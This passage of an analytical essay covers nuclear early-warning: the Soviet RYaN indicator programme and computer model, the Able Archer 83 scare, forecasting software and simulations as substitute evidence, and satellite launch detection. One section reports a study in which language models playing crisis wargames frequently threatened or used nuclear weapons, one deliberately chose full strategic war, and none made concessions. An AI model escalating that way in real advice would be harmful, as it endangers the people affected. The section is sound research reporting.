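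Other entries were much better. The distribution of nuclear bombs to aircraft outside the alert force, for example, is specific and would be rare in peacetime, though an outsider would have trouble seeing it. In his comments on the papers in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, Nate Jones, a historian of the period, finds that the full catalogue makes RYaN look more rational than the shorter list historians had before. He points out that RYaN's officers identified two special aircraft from which the US president could govern during a nuclear war. American agencies worked in a similar way. The CIA drew up its own list of warning indicators for its stations abroad, and a US Army training course teaches that an observer might have predicted the attack on Iraq in January 1991 from pizza deliveries to the Pentagon.

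The larger weakness is that much of the list describes a country mobilising for a long war. About a third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have fired without preparations such as slaughtering cattle. Fischer, in his commentary in the same collection, thinks some indicators mirrored how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared. He suspects that the KGB's institute had little other information and reused the lessons of the German invasion of 1941, a conventional attack by an army of millions.

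### What the East Germans covered

The KGB relied heavily on its allies, especially the East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi. The Stasi's foreign intelligence service, under Markus Wolf, had agents inside NATO headquarters. At the end of the 1980s, East German services had about 3,000 agents in West Germany and West Berlin.

The East Germans were slow to start, and were still discussing concepts and organisation with the KGB in August 1984. Erich Mielke, the minister, did not order the whole Stasi to make early recognition of an attack its absolute priority until 15 February 1985. Wolf's service then took more than a year to set up a centre to monitor the indicators. It gave selected agents equipment to report immediately, because its usual secret meetings and hiding places for messages took too long to arrange. Mielke also wanted the system to cover a war that grew out of a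 crisis in central Europe. According to Fischer, the Soviets ignored him and kept the system focused on a surprise attack on the Soviet Union.

Jones calls the Stasi the KGB's primary source of foreign intelligence, but the advisory board reports that the head of RYaN ranked Czechoslovak intelligence second only to the KGB in meeting the programme's requirements, and the East Germans third. That ranking seems to date from around early 1984, before the East Germans had begun to collect systematically, so both accounts may be right.

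In a progress report, Wolf's service said that it covered 226 of 292 indicators, or 77 per cent, "though to varying degree". Schaefer and colleagues date the report to May 1985 in one place and to 1986 in others, and attribute the list of 292 sometimes to the KGB and sometimes to the East Germans. The English translation of the KGB's 1984 catalogue has only about 250 entries (about 200 specific signs under nearly 60 broader headings), so the list of 292 may be a later version or the East Germans' own.

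The 77 per cent figure is the share of indicators that someone was watching at least some of the time, not the share of attacks the service would have detected. The 66 indicators it did not cover may have been the most important. The service's main aim was to place agents in the West's decision-making centres who could obtain documents on a decision for war, and Fischer notes that in 1986 it admitted it had not achieved this.

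### The computer model

The computer model used statistics on national strength. Military and economic specialists built it around some 40,000 weighted elements, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, and chose them from the factors that they believed had decided the Second World War. A KGB unit of about 200 people entered new data. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The model gave the combined economic, military and political power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and measured Soviet power against it:

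score = 100 × Soviet power / American power

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, received monthly reports based on the model. The KGB's analysts had initially hoped the score would gradually rise with technological progress, but it fell.

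The model measured the United States' motive to attack. The analysts assumed that the country might be inclined to attack if it ever became decisively stronger, and they built the model to show when that point was near. But the balance of power changes slowly and for many reasons. If American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would have dropped from 45 to 40 (45 / 1.125 = 40). An economic boom could have contributed to that drop without any change at an American missile base.

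Even if the assumption was right, the score could not show when an attack would come. If it stayed at 45 for a year and the United States attacked one day that year, the score would have been the same the day before the attack as on all the quiet days. Its likelihood ratio for an attack in a given week would therefore have been close to one. At most, the score could have justified a higher base rate for the whole year.

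The assumption also had little historical support. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, although it had few bombs in those years.

The model's pessimistic results reflected a real weakness. American analysts later ran simulations that approximated the model and found that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to meet their wartime objectives. This vulnerability explains why Soviet leaders might have worried, but it was not evidence that an attack was imminent.

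The score may have been more dangerous as a guide to Soviet action. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The advisory board also repeats a claim, from a redacted source, that the Soviet Union would then have launched a preemptive attack within a few weeks. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the score or that anyone had tied the model to military operations. It suspected, though, that the model appealed to the leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. That would be an early case of automation bias, but the board had no record of how the leaders used the score.

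### One name for two things

The sources do not show that a single machine took in reports about blood banks and calculated the danger of war, although popular accounts often merge the catalogue and the model in this way. The board describes weighted data, but Fischer found no sign in the East German papers that either service had ranked its indicators or given them numerical weights, and the KGB catalogue of 1984 contains no such weights. These findings are compatible if the weights applied to the statistics in the model and the catalogue was only a list of things for officers to look for.

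The two may still have been connected. The board uses the name VRYAN for both, and writes that even innocuous information from public sources ended up in "the data base". Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain, also described a large computer model with numbers and relative weights, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence. According to Schaefer and colleagues, the East German papers mention attempts to process the indicators by computer, and software problems that apparently nobody solved. Wolf remarked in 1984 that, judging by past Soviet experience, such computer plans risked never being carried out. No source explains how an indicator such as a full car park at the White House would have changed the score.

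Because the signs had no weights, the officers in Moscow had to combine them by judgment. Fischer could not find any threshold at which the number of signs would have amounted to a warning, and the officers had no past attack to compare the number with.

### Reports that nobody believed

Gordievsky called RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Headquarters required officers abroad to report alarming information even if they were sceptical of it. It then became alarmed by their reports and demanded more.

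According to the advisory board, none of the political officers in London who worked mainly on RYaN believed that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing for war. They kept reporting anyway. In March 1984 the chief had one of them send a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, the American missile base in England. The story came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format that London had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent a second urgent message that month after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles.

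KGB officers in London also reported a local appeal for blood donors, because blood drives were on their list of things to report. Headquarters praised this report as especially interesting. Since KGB officers did not usually name their specific sources, a reader in Moscow could not easily tell a well-placed agent's report from a newspaper cutting.

The officers in London would have reported the blood appeal whether or not an attack was coming, because they had a standing order and a fortnightly deadline, and their superiors praised them for complying. The report's likelihood ratio was therefore about one, however alarming it looked in Moscow.

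Officers had to report even when they had seen nothing. A long series of such reports would have given Moscow a peacetime false-alarm rate for each sign. But the officers forwarded any "evidence" they could find, and those in London often failed to send their fortnightly report.

Senior officials saw some of these problems. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the indicators needed to be revised and made more precise. He also spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf added a note that his service must constantly assess whether developments "actually constitute a crisis or not". Jones infers that both men worried that a false warning might lead Soviet forces to strike first. Wolf wrote in his memoirs that he had found the effort a burdensome waste of time but could not question orders from above.

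### How it ended

To KGB officers in London, RYaN seemed to be losing importance by 1985. They noticed that Moscow's instructions were becoming a ritual and that headquarters was now more concerned about an American breakthrough in weapons technology. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYaN with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with "a strong Russian expletive". The advisory board suggests that the change came partly because the attack the leaders had expected for more than two years had not happened.

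But the organisation in Moscow was growing. In July 1984 Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, created a new division to monitor the indicators around the clock. He set aside 300 posts for the programme, of which about 50 had been filled, according to Fischer's reading of the papers. The KGB had trouble finding people qualified for warning work. In 1989 RYaN still ranked third among the priorities of the KGB's foreign intelligence branch.

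Twenty monthly summaries survive from August 1986 to April 1989. The one for September 1987, whose title refers to indicators of a sudden nuclear missile attack, reports on NATO's elimination of nuclear missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, said RYaN had been reduced to regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Those reports were correct, but they would have been correct even if nobody had looked for signs of an attack. An analyst could use the summaries to study how often the signs appeared in peacetime, but they cover a period when relations were improving and would be of little use for studying a crisis.

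### Able Archer 83

The most serious claim about RYaN is that it helped bring the world close to nuclear war in November 1983. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. East-West relations were already very bad. In September the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and its satellite warning system had falsely reported an American missile launch. The first Pershing II missiles were due to arrive within weeks.

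In earlier exercises the imaginary NATO forces had been on general alert throughout, but in the 1983 exercise the staff took them through each stage from normal readiness to general alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

According to the advisory board, the Soviet reaction was unprecedented. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and the Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Ordinary flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, which the board thinks was probably meant to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told its stations in Western Europe to report on a heightened alert at American bases and to look for signs of an imminent attack.

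The American officers in charge of the exercise did nothing, although they had evidence that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. The board thinks this was the right choice, but that the officers acted on instinct because they had received no guidance on how Soviet thinking might have changed. Intelligence analysts did not work out everything that had happened until long afterwards. In May 1984 they concluded with confidence that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war, and that talk of one was propaganda against American missiles in Europe. They argued that if the Soviet Union had feared an attack, it would have raised the readiness of more than a few air units.

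The board objected that the analysts had counted units they had no information about as units whose readiness had not changed. A program would make the same mistake if it recorded a cloudy day as a day with no launchers outside their shelters. The halt in flying also overlapped with a Soviet public holiday, which gave the analysts a harmless explanation for it.

The board had "little doubt" that the Soviet Union was genuinely worried, but found it hard to say how deeply. The board saw no evidence of large-scale preparations for war. Because Soviet commanders ordered many of the steps in secret, it concluded that their forces were either preparing to strike first or trying to gain a minimum ability to retaliate without provoking an attack. The board still could not tell which more than six years later, when it had a defector's account and secret documents.

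Jones gives more weight to the connection with RYaN. He notes that the catalogue listed several things that happened during Able Archer or the larger exercise around it, such as large airlifts of troops and the use of protective gear against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. NATO had flown 16,000 troops from the United States to Europe that autumn under radio silence. But the surviving catalogue dates from 1984, so its compilers may have added some of these signs because they had seen them in the exercise. The KGB already had seven binders of possible indicators in October 1983, but historians do not have them. Jones says that the East German papers do not settle the matter.

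Colom Piella argues that RYaN could not have reported an attack in November 1983 because it was not yet operational. He thinks it remained a project until 1984 and may never have worked fully. He cites Wolf and Viktor Cherkashin, the KGB's second-in-command in Washington, who both indicated that the system was not running at the time. The East German papers support him. A summary of talks with Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, is dated the first day of Able Archer and records him as saying that there had been no central decisions on RYaN yet. The historian Simon Miles also disputes the story of a near-war.

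Colom Piella also questions Gordievsky, on whom much of the usual story depends. Nobody has produced the telegram of 8 or 9 November, and Gordievsky could have misread or exaggerated it. By his own account, the telegram implied that a countdown to an attack was only one of several possible explanations for the supposed alert. As a KGB officer, he would not have had access to the GRU's military indicators. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, says that he received an urgent message during the exercise asking whether NATO was preparing to attack, and that his answer saved the world, but there is no proof of that message either.

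Some of the disagreement comes from the word "operational". Officers were already collecting information for RYaN in 1983. Besides Gordievsky, the advisory board cites another Warsaw Pact intelligence officer, who said that a year-old order from Moscow to look for signs of an American nuclear strike had kept him busy with a major NATO exercise that November. The KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982 also mention increased intelligence work on the danger of a sudden attack. But the division meant to evaluate the reports did not yet exist, and neither did an agreed catalogue for the allies, so in November 1983 Moscow was probably receiving reports without a working system for combining them.

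This makes it unlikely that RYaN produced a formal warning of attack during Able Archer. It does not rule out a nuclear crisis, although Colom Piella concludes that there was none. Military intelligence, intercepted messages or the exercise itself could have alarmed Soviet leaders, and he accepts that nobody has satisfactorily explained the unusual movements of Soviet forces.

Soviet leaders may also have been less afraid than they sounded. In 1981, the year he launched RYaN, Andropov told Mielke privately that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one, adding that he might be wrong. In May 1983 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Politburo that he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. After seeing the East German papers, Fischer wrote that he had been too impressed by the stark tone of Gordievsky's material.

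If the advisory board and Jones are right, RYaN made a dangerous month worse. Its officers reported warning signs they did not believe, and Moscow could not reliably tell an exercise from an attack. If Colom Piella is right, the Soviet Union had spent four years on the problem without producing a usable warning system, and RYaN did not contribute to any fears its leaders had during Able Archer. Opening the Soviet archives could settle which account is closer to the truth.

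## Simulations, war games and forecasts of other wars as substitute evidence

The KGB seems to have modelled part of its catalogue for RYaN on the German invasion of 1941, because it had no nuclear attack to study. Designers of modern tools have more substitutes: other surprise attacks, forecasts of ordinary wars, companies' records of past predictions, simulations, and expert opinion. Each can test some part of a warning tool, but none contains a state preparing a preemptive nuclear attack, so anyone who relies on them has to argue that methods that worked on the substitutes would also work on such an attack.

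### Surprise attacks with conventional weapons

There have been enough conventional wars to count how often a sign came before an attack and how often it appeared without one. The second count is harder because historians rarely write about troop movements that led to nothing. For each of six attacks, the table lists one sign that came before it and an occasion when much the same sign appeared but no attack followed.

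| Attack | A sign beforehand | A similar sign without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Japan on the United States, December 1941 | American naval intelligence lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers | It had lost track of them earlier that year |
| Israel on Egypt, June 1967 | Both countries massed troops near their border | They did so in February 1960 and then withdrew |
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, October 1973 | Egypt massed troops at the Suez Canal during an exercise | Egypt had held earlier exercises there |
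| Russia on Ukraine, February 2022 | Russia massed troops near Ukraine | It did so in spring 2021 and announced a withdrawal |
| Israel, then the United States, on Iran, June 2025 | Washington ordered some embassy staff out of Iraq | It did so in May 2019 |
| The United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | American forces gathered in the region | Washington sent a carrier and bombers there in May 2019 |

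An analyst who studies only famous attacks can estimate a sign's sensitivity but not its false-alarm rate. If a sign appeared before all six attacks but also on 54 other occasions, an attack would have followed it only one time in ten. To find the real number of false alarms, researchers would have to list every large exercise and mobilisation near a disputed border, including those that governments kept quiet.

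A false alarm can also change how people interpret the next warning sign. In May 1973, Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that did not come. In October, its military intelligence thought the Egyptian troops at the Suez Canal were there for another exercise. It also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel. The night before the attack, a well-placed Egyptian source told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Israel began full mobilisation only a few hours before the fighting started.

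The 1967 war is the closest of the six to a preemptive attack. In May, Egypt sent its army into Sinai, expelled the UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt had meant to attack, so we can't know whether an Israeli tool that flagged Egyptian attack preparations would have been right. An Egyptian tool for detecting Israeli preparations would be easier to score, because Israel did attack. But Israel had sent thousands of reservists on leave the weekend before, which looked like a step back from war.

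Diplomacy was also a poor guide to whether an attack was coming. Japanese envoys were still negotiating in Washington in December 1941. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian officials were due to meet in Oman. In February 2026 the press reported progress in the Geneva talks, and the language models that Li and colleagues tested disagreed about how much that mattered. A program trained on these cases might learn to treat talks as a sign of an attack, but talks also take place in most crises that end peacefully.

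For months before Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials warned that it would. French intelligence saw the same build-up but thought an invasion unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm. According to later press accounts, the Americans also had intelligence on Russia's war plans. Their success is therefore good evidence that secret sources are valuable, but weaker evidence that a program could have predicted the invasion from the build-up alone.

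It is uncertain how much of this applies to a nuclear first strike. An invading army has to gather near the border, but missiles on alert can be launched from where they are. Most of these attackers also had little reason to fear destruction in return. Egypt and Syria did attack a country that probably had nuclear weapons, but they wanted to recover occupied land, not to destroy its arsenal. If visible troop movements came before 95 per cent of invasions and occurred on 5 per cent of other days, the likelihood ratio would be 19. If they came before only 20 per cent of nuclear first strikes, it would be 4. An analyst cannot tell from the history of conventional war which ratio to use.

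Conventional cases are more useful for working out when a government should watch more closely for a nuclear attack. Such an attack would probably grow out of a conventional war or the threat of one, so a tool that gave good warning of conventional war would help identify those periods. The government would still have to guess the chance that such a war would turn nuclear.

### Programs that forecast wars

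Researchers can score forecasts of ordinary conflict because wars begin, spread or end every year. In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues reviewed systems that make such forecasts for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They found that none could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, but they relied on published research and interviews with officials, academics and companies, and did not test the systems themselves. Some interviewees doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a war breaks out.

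These forecasting systems differ in what they predict and how far ahead. Some give each country a risk score, and a few of these are said to look two years ahead. Others forecast the outcome of an event that people already expect, such as an election, usually weeks or months ahead. A third group predicts where events will happen, often within the next week. A warning of nuclear attack would need the precision of the short-range systems for an event far rarer than those they were built to predict.

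A model can also score well with predictions that nobody needs. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts that Denmark will be stable in two years' time and Niger will be unstable. Forecasts of war have the same weakness, because most wars under way this year will continue next year. Suppose that 30 of 150 countries are at war. A year later, 27 of them are still at war, three are at peace, and three other countries have gone to war. A model that predicts "the same as last year" for every country will be right about 144 of them, or 96 per cent, but will miss every new war.

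Published tests often concern places where there is already fighting. The system in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, for example, forecasts escalation in five countries with ongoing conflicts. Forecasting escalation is harder than predicting that a war will continue, but it still tests how existing wars change. The program can use data on weeks of recent violence, whereas a government trying to foresee a first strike would have no record of earlier strikes by the same attacker. A program that always predicted no escalation would have been right in 79 per cent of the test cases.

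Prediction can work better where attacks are common. Balakrishnan and colleagues point to Raven Sentry, a US military program that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The Taliban attacked often enough for the program's developers to compare its predictions with results and correct it. This suggests that software can find useful patterns before an attack, provided it has many attacks to learn from.

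AI systems have improved since the 2025 review, and in 2026 they made further gains in forecasting tournaments. In these contests, people and programs give probabilities for questions that will have a clear answer within weeks or months. Good results are still weak evidence about very small probabilities, partly because of the scoring. Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the average of

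(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 2 per cent. On average this twentyfold exaggeration adds only (0.02 − 0.001)², or about 0.0004, to his score on that question. A forecaster could therefore win a tournament while exaggerating every very small risk by a factor of twenty.

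A more relevant contest would score programs only on new wars, not continuing ones, and would count the wars each program predicted separately from its false alarms. New wars between states are rare, so such a contest might take decades to show whether a program's success was due to skill or luck.

### Rhombus Power's record

Rhombus Power, an American company, makes some of the boldest claims. Its software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 right. The New Republic identifies the product as Ambient, which Rhombus describes as a "digital nervous system". The figures were published without a definition of a prediction, a rule for deciding which ones came true, or the name of an outside checker.

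The definition matters because 32,000 predictions a year is about 88 a day, and they could range from whether a country will invade another to whether a ship will leave port. If a program issues the same forecast every morning for a month, a company could count it as one prediction or as thirty. It could also count a forecast of "increased tension" as correct after almost any week with bad news.

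Even an honest count would be a poor measure of how well the software predicts rare attacks. Suppose that 100 of the 32,000 predictions concerned attacks that took place, and that the software missed all of them. Those misses would lower its overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. An accuracy of 78 per cent is also not obviously better than always answering "no", which would have scored 79 per cent in the conflict-forecasting test described above. To judge the figure, a buyer would need to know how a simple rule performed on the same 32,000 questions.

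The company's best-known claim is that it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Star's *US intelligence agencies’ embrace of generative AI* (2024) reports that Rhombus did so four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty, for an unnamed US government client. In The National (2023), its founder and chief executive, Anshu Roy, said that processing years of data had helped his team assess Russia's intentions in late 2021. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the predictions "reportedly accurate", but their source is an Associated Press story with the same headline as The Star's, so these accounts are not independent confirmations.

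Rhombus may well have put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 80 per cent four months beforehand. That would have been a bold forecast in late October 2021, when Russian troops were again gathering near Ukraine. But a single forecast is limited evidence of skill. If another analyst had put the chance at 40 per cent, the invasion would favour Rhombus's forecast over his by a factor of only two. It would also help to know how many other invasions the company rated at 80 per cent. If it was well calibrated, about one in five of those should not have happened, and a company has little reason to publicise them. Checking the claim by its adviser Stanley McChrystal that it did better than American intelligence would require dated forecasts from both on the same question.

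Rhombus also says it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches, according to The Star. These alerts would be a much better test of its software. North Korea tests missiles fairly often, and satellites and radars can confirm each launch. An independent checker could collect the alerts before the launches, count how many were followed by a launch within, say, 48 hours, and count the launches that came without an alert. Good results would show that the software can recognise preparations for a missile test. A state preparing an attack might hide steps it takes openly before a test, but predicting tests is still closer to nuclear warning than most of what a company could measure.

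Rhombus officials told Politico, in an interview quoted by The New Republic, that they had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan. They said their software had identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. This claim is hard to verify, because almost any judgment that no nuclear attack is coming will turn out to be correct. Checking it would involve finding out what the software had detected that distinguished this activity from real preparations, and whether anyone had been about to make the mistake.

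### Simulated attacks

When real data are scarce, developers can write a program that generates imaginary crises, decide which ones end in an attack, and use the results as training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose doing this on a large scale for strategic warning. Governments would first collect better data on past conflicts, including leaders' beliefs and ways of thinking. They would then compare existing models, and finally build a simulation, partly with synthetic data, that could run thousands of times to show how a conflict might start.

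Running a simulation many times can make its results look more certain than they are. Suppose a designer assumes that 90 per cent of attackers disperse their bombers first. After a million simulated attacks, a program trained on them will estimate the figure at 90 per cent, with a statistical margin of about 0.06 percentage points either way. That margin measures how precisely the program has learned the designer's assumption. If only 30 per cent of real attackers would disperse their bombers first, another million runs would not correct the error.

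Simulated attacks can still reveal some faults in a warning tool. Engineers can send a thousand made-up reports through it to check whether it loses any, counts copies as independent evidence, or takes six hours to send an urgent alert. They can also remove one warning sign and check whether the score changes sensibly. If two teams write simulations independently, engineers can train the tool on one team's simulations and test it on the other's. A poor result would show that the tool depends on one team's assumptions, while a good result would be more encouraging but not conclusive, because both teams may have made the same mistake.

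A simulation should include false signs as well as missing ones. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated within hours of Indian strikes on Pakistan on 10 May 2025. Developers can test whether a tool would detect that no other source supported such a recording. But they already know how this deception worked, and a future one may work differently.

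War games add human players, who can surprise the designers by misunderstanding something, choosing an option that nobody had considered, or sending a message that the other side reads as a threat. But the players know that no city will be destroyed, and the designers choose the forces, the timetable and the starting crisis. The frequency of nuclear attacks in such games therefore cannot be used to estimate their frequency in the world.

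Jacquelyn Schneider directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Futurism quotes her as saying she has heard commanders ask for AI that could take all the results of a war game and tell them the solution in a crisis. Such a system would base its advice on the choices players made in an invented crisis, and a commander might mistake that advice for a lesson from experience.

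### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Developers could produce far more simulated crises by replacing human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash behave in such simulations. All three models now have successors. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

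The models led two fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 but a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions, but not the numbers the simulation used to rank them.

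Journalists reporting on such a study can easily confuse threatening to use nuclear weapons with using them. Payne counts several levels of escalation separately. Nuclear signalling begins when a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. A limited nuclear strike on a military target crosses the tactical threshold, and full strategic war means an attack on the capital and population centres.

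| Level reached | Share of the 21 games | Claude's games | Gemini's games | GPT-5.2's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% by at least one side, 95% by both | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical threshold or higher | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat or higher | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic war | three instances | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figure of 95 per cent appears twice, once for games in which both sides used signalling and once for games in which at least one side crossed the tactical threshold. Payne describes the second as tactical nuclear use, but two of the actions above that threshold are threats to launch a strategic strike, which a side could make before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. The second figure may therefore include games with a severe threat but no nuclear explosion. The example quotations and the descriptions of individual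 games clearly show, however, that the models often did use tactical weapons.

Full strategic war was rare. It occurred three times, and only one was deliberate: Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a game. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a last nuclear warning in one and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation's accident rule raised it to full strategic war. The rule gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps higher, and the opponent did not learn that the increase was an accident.

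The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Strategic threats had little effect on territory until one side had crossed the tactical threshold. These rules are defensible, but they are assumptions about how nuclear threats work. Following the results from turn to turn could make a model more aggressive, so the scoring partly explains how often the models used nuclear weapons.

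GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended on the scenario. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games with no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and in every game with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to time pressure. Anyone using GPT-5.2 to simulate an adversary could therefore have produced very different training data just by choosing a different scenario.

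One scenario is especially close to a warning of preemptive attack. In its prompt, the models read that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear strike, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. This tests how a model responds to a warning it has been told to believe, not whether it can judge the warning. In one of these games, Claude nevertheless reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for preparations to attack, and chose to de-escalate. This was a sensible answer to one of the hardest problems in pre-launch warning. But the game could not show whether it was correct, because the scenario declared the danger to be real.

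The models' predictions of each other's moves are more useful as evidence because they can be checked against the next turn. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 per cent of the time, on a scale up to 1,000, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. Between 6 and 11 per cent of their predictions were at least 200 points too low, and some of these errors came at critical moments. In one game, Gemini's output mentioned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strategic strike but predicted another threat, and Gemini then lost to a full nuclear attack. A good average score concealed this failure to predict an attack, the most important kind of error, and Rhombus's figures could conceal the same kind of failure.

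In all the games, the simulated leaders also never chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest choice they made was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time. Human leaders do make concessions, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. A program trained on these games would have no examples of a crisis that ended in such a bargain, and would probably treat a nuclear alert as more dangerous than it is.

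Payne thinks such simulations could become a powerful research tool if researchers first calibrate them against human reasoning. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. More games would give better estimates of how these models behave under these rules. Calibration is harder, because researchers can compare the models with human players in war games and with leaders in past crises, but not with leaders who decided on a preemptive nuclear attack.

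### What agreement among experts is worth

Experts are the obvious people to consult about which signs, weights and scenarios to use. They can remove signs that make no technical sense and suggest innocent explanations that a programmer would miss. If specialists in missiles, intelligence and politics all reject a sign, a designer has good reason to leave it out.

When experts agree on a probability, it is tempting to treat their agreement as confirmation. But they may have read the same histories, trained in the same institutions and learned of the same secret reports. By the formula used earlier for linked sources, 36 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about two independent ones:

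36 / [1 + (35 × 0.5)] = 1.9

On 19 September 1962, after the first Soviet nuclear missiles had arrived in Cuba, American intelligence agencies formally estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put them there. They reasoned that it had never based such missiles outside its own territory and that the risk seemed too great. This reasoning was sensible, but the estimate would still have been wrong if more analysts had reasoned the same way and agreed with it.

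The method of asking experts can also create agreement. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer separately, read a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. This can expose a misunderstanding or bring out a fact that only one person knew. It can also make people move towards the average because they do not want to look foolish. If the range of estimates narrows from 1–50 per cent to 8–12 per cent and nobody has produced new evidence, the experts agree more closely but are no better informed.

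Designers can test experts on questions with known answers, such as how often a certain country moved its mobile missiles last year or how long a past mobilisation took, and give more weight to those who do well. Checking the experts' stated confidence as well as their answers would identify those who regularly claim to know more than they do. But it would not show who is right about the signs of a first strike, because no answer is available for that question.

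Disagreement between experts is often more useful to a designer than the average of their estimates. If one expert thinks a sign would precede 90 per cent of attacks and another thinks 20 per cent, the designer can run the tool with both figures. If the result barely changes, the dispute does not matter for that warning. If the estimated chance of an attack moves from 2 per cent to 40 per cent, the people who receive the warning need to see both numbers and the reason for the difference.

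Agreement between different substitutes also calls for caution, because they may share sources. Experts write the war games, and language models learn from texts that experts wrote. Payne suggests that the models' willingness to use tactical nuclear weapons may come partly from Cold War writings that treated such weapons as usable. If an expert panel, a simulation and a language model all produced the same sign of an imminent strike, all three results might come from one idea from the 1960s.

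## Why missile-launch detectors can be tested and attack forecasts cannot

Launch detectors can be tested on real launches, because countries test missiles and put satellites into orbit every year. Engineers know exactly when their own country's rockets lift off, and other instruments confirm many foreign launches, so engineers can measure what share of launches a satellite detected, how quickly it reported them, and how often it reported a launch that never happened.

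In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), US defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter of about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches, apparently each year. At that rate, it would take about six months for a detector to encounter the 29 launches needed to demonstrate a sensitivity of 90 per cent. It would take at least 700 years for as many preemptive nuclear attacks to occur.

### How a satellite recognises a rocket

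*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the American satellites of the time swept a line of about 6,000 infrared detectors across the face of the Earth every ten seconds. The detectors responded only to narrow bands of infrared in which hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, the main products of burning rocket fuel, shine brightly. The cold lower atmosphere absorbs the same bands, which hides most of the sunlight reflected from clouds and sea, but also hides the missile for about a minute, until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. The satellite sent every signal above a set threshold to the ground, where comparing successive sweeps removed the spots that had not moved.

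These satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Their false alarms are also on record. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counts the conference calls that American command posts held to assess what the sensors had picked up.

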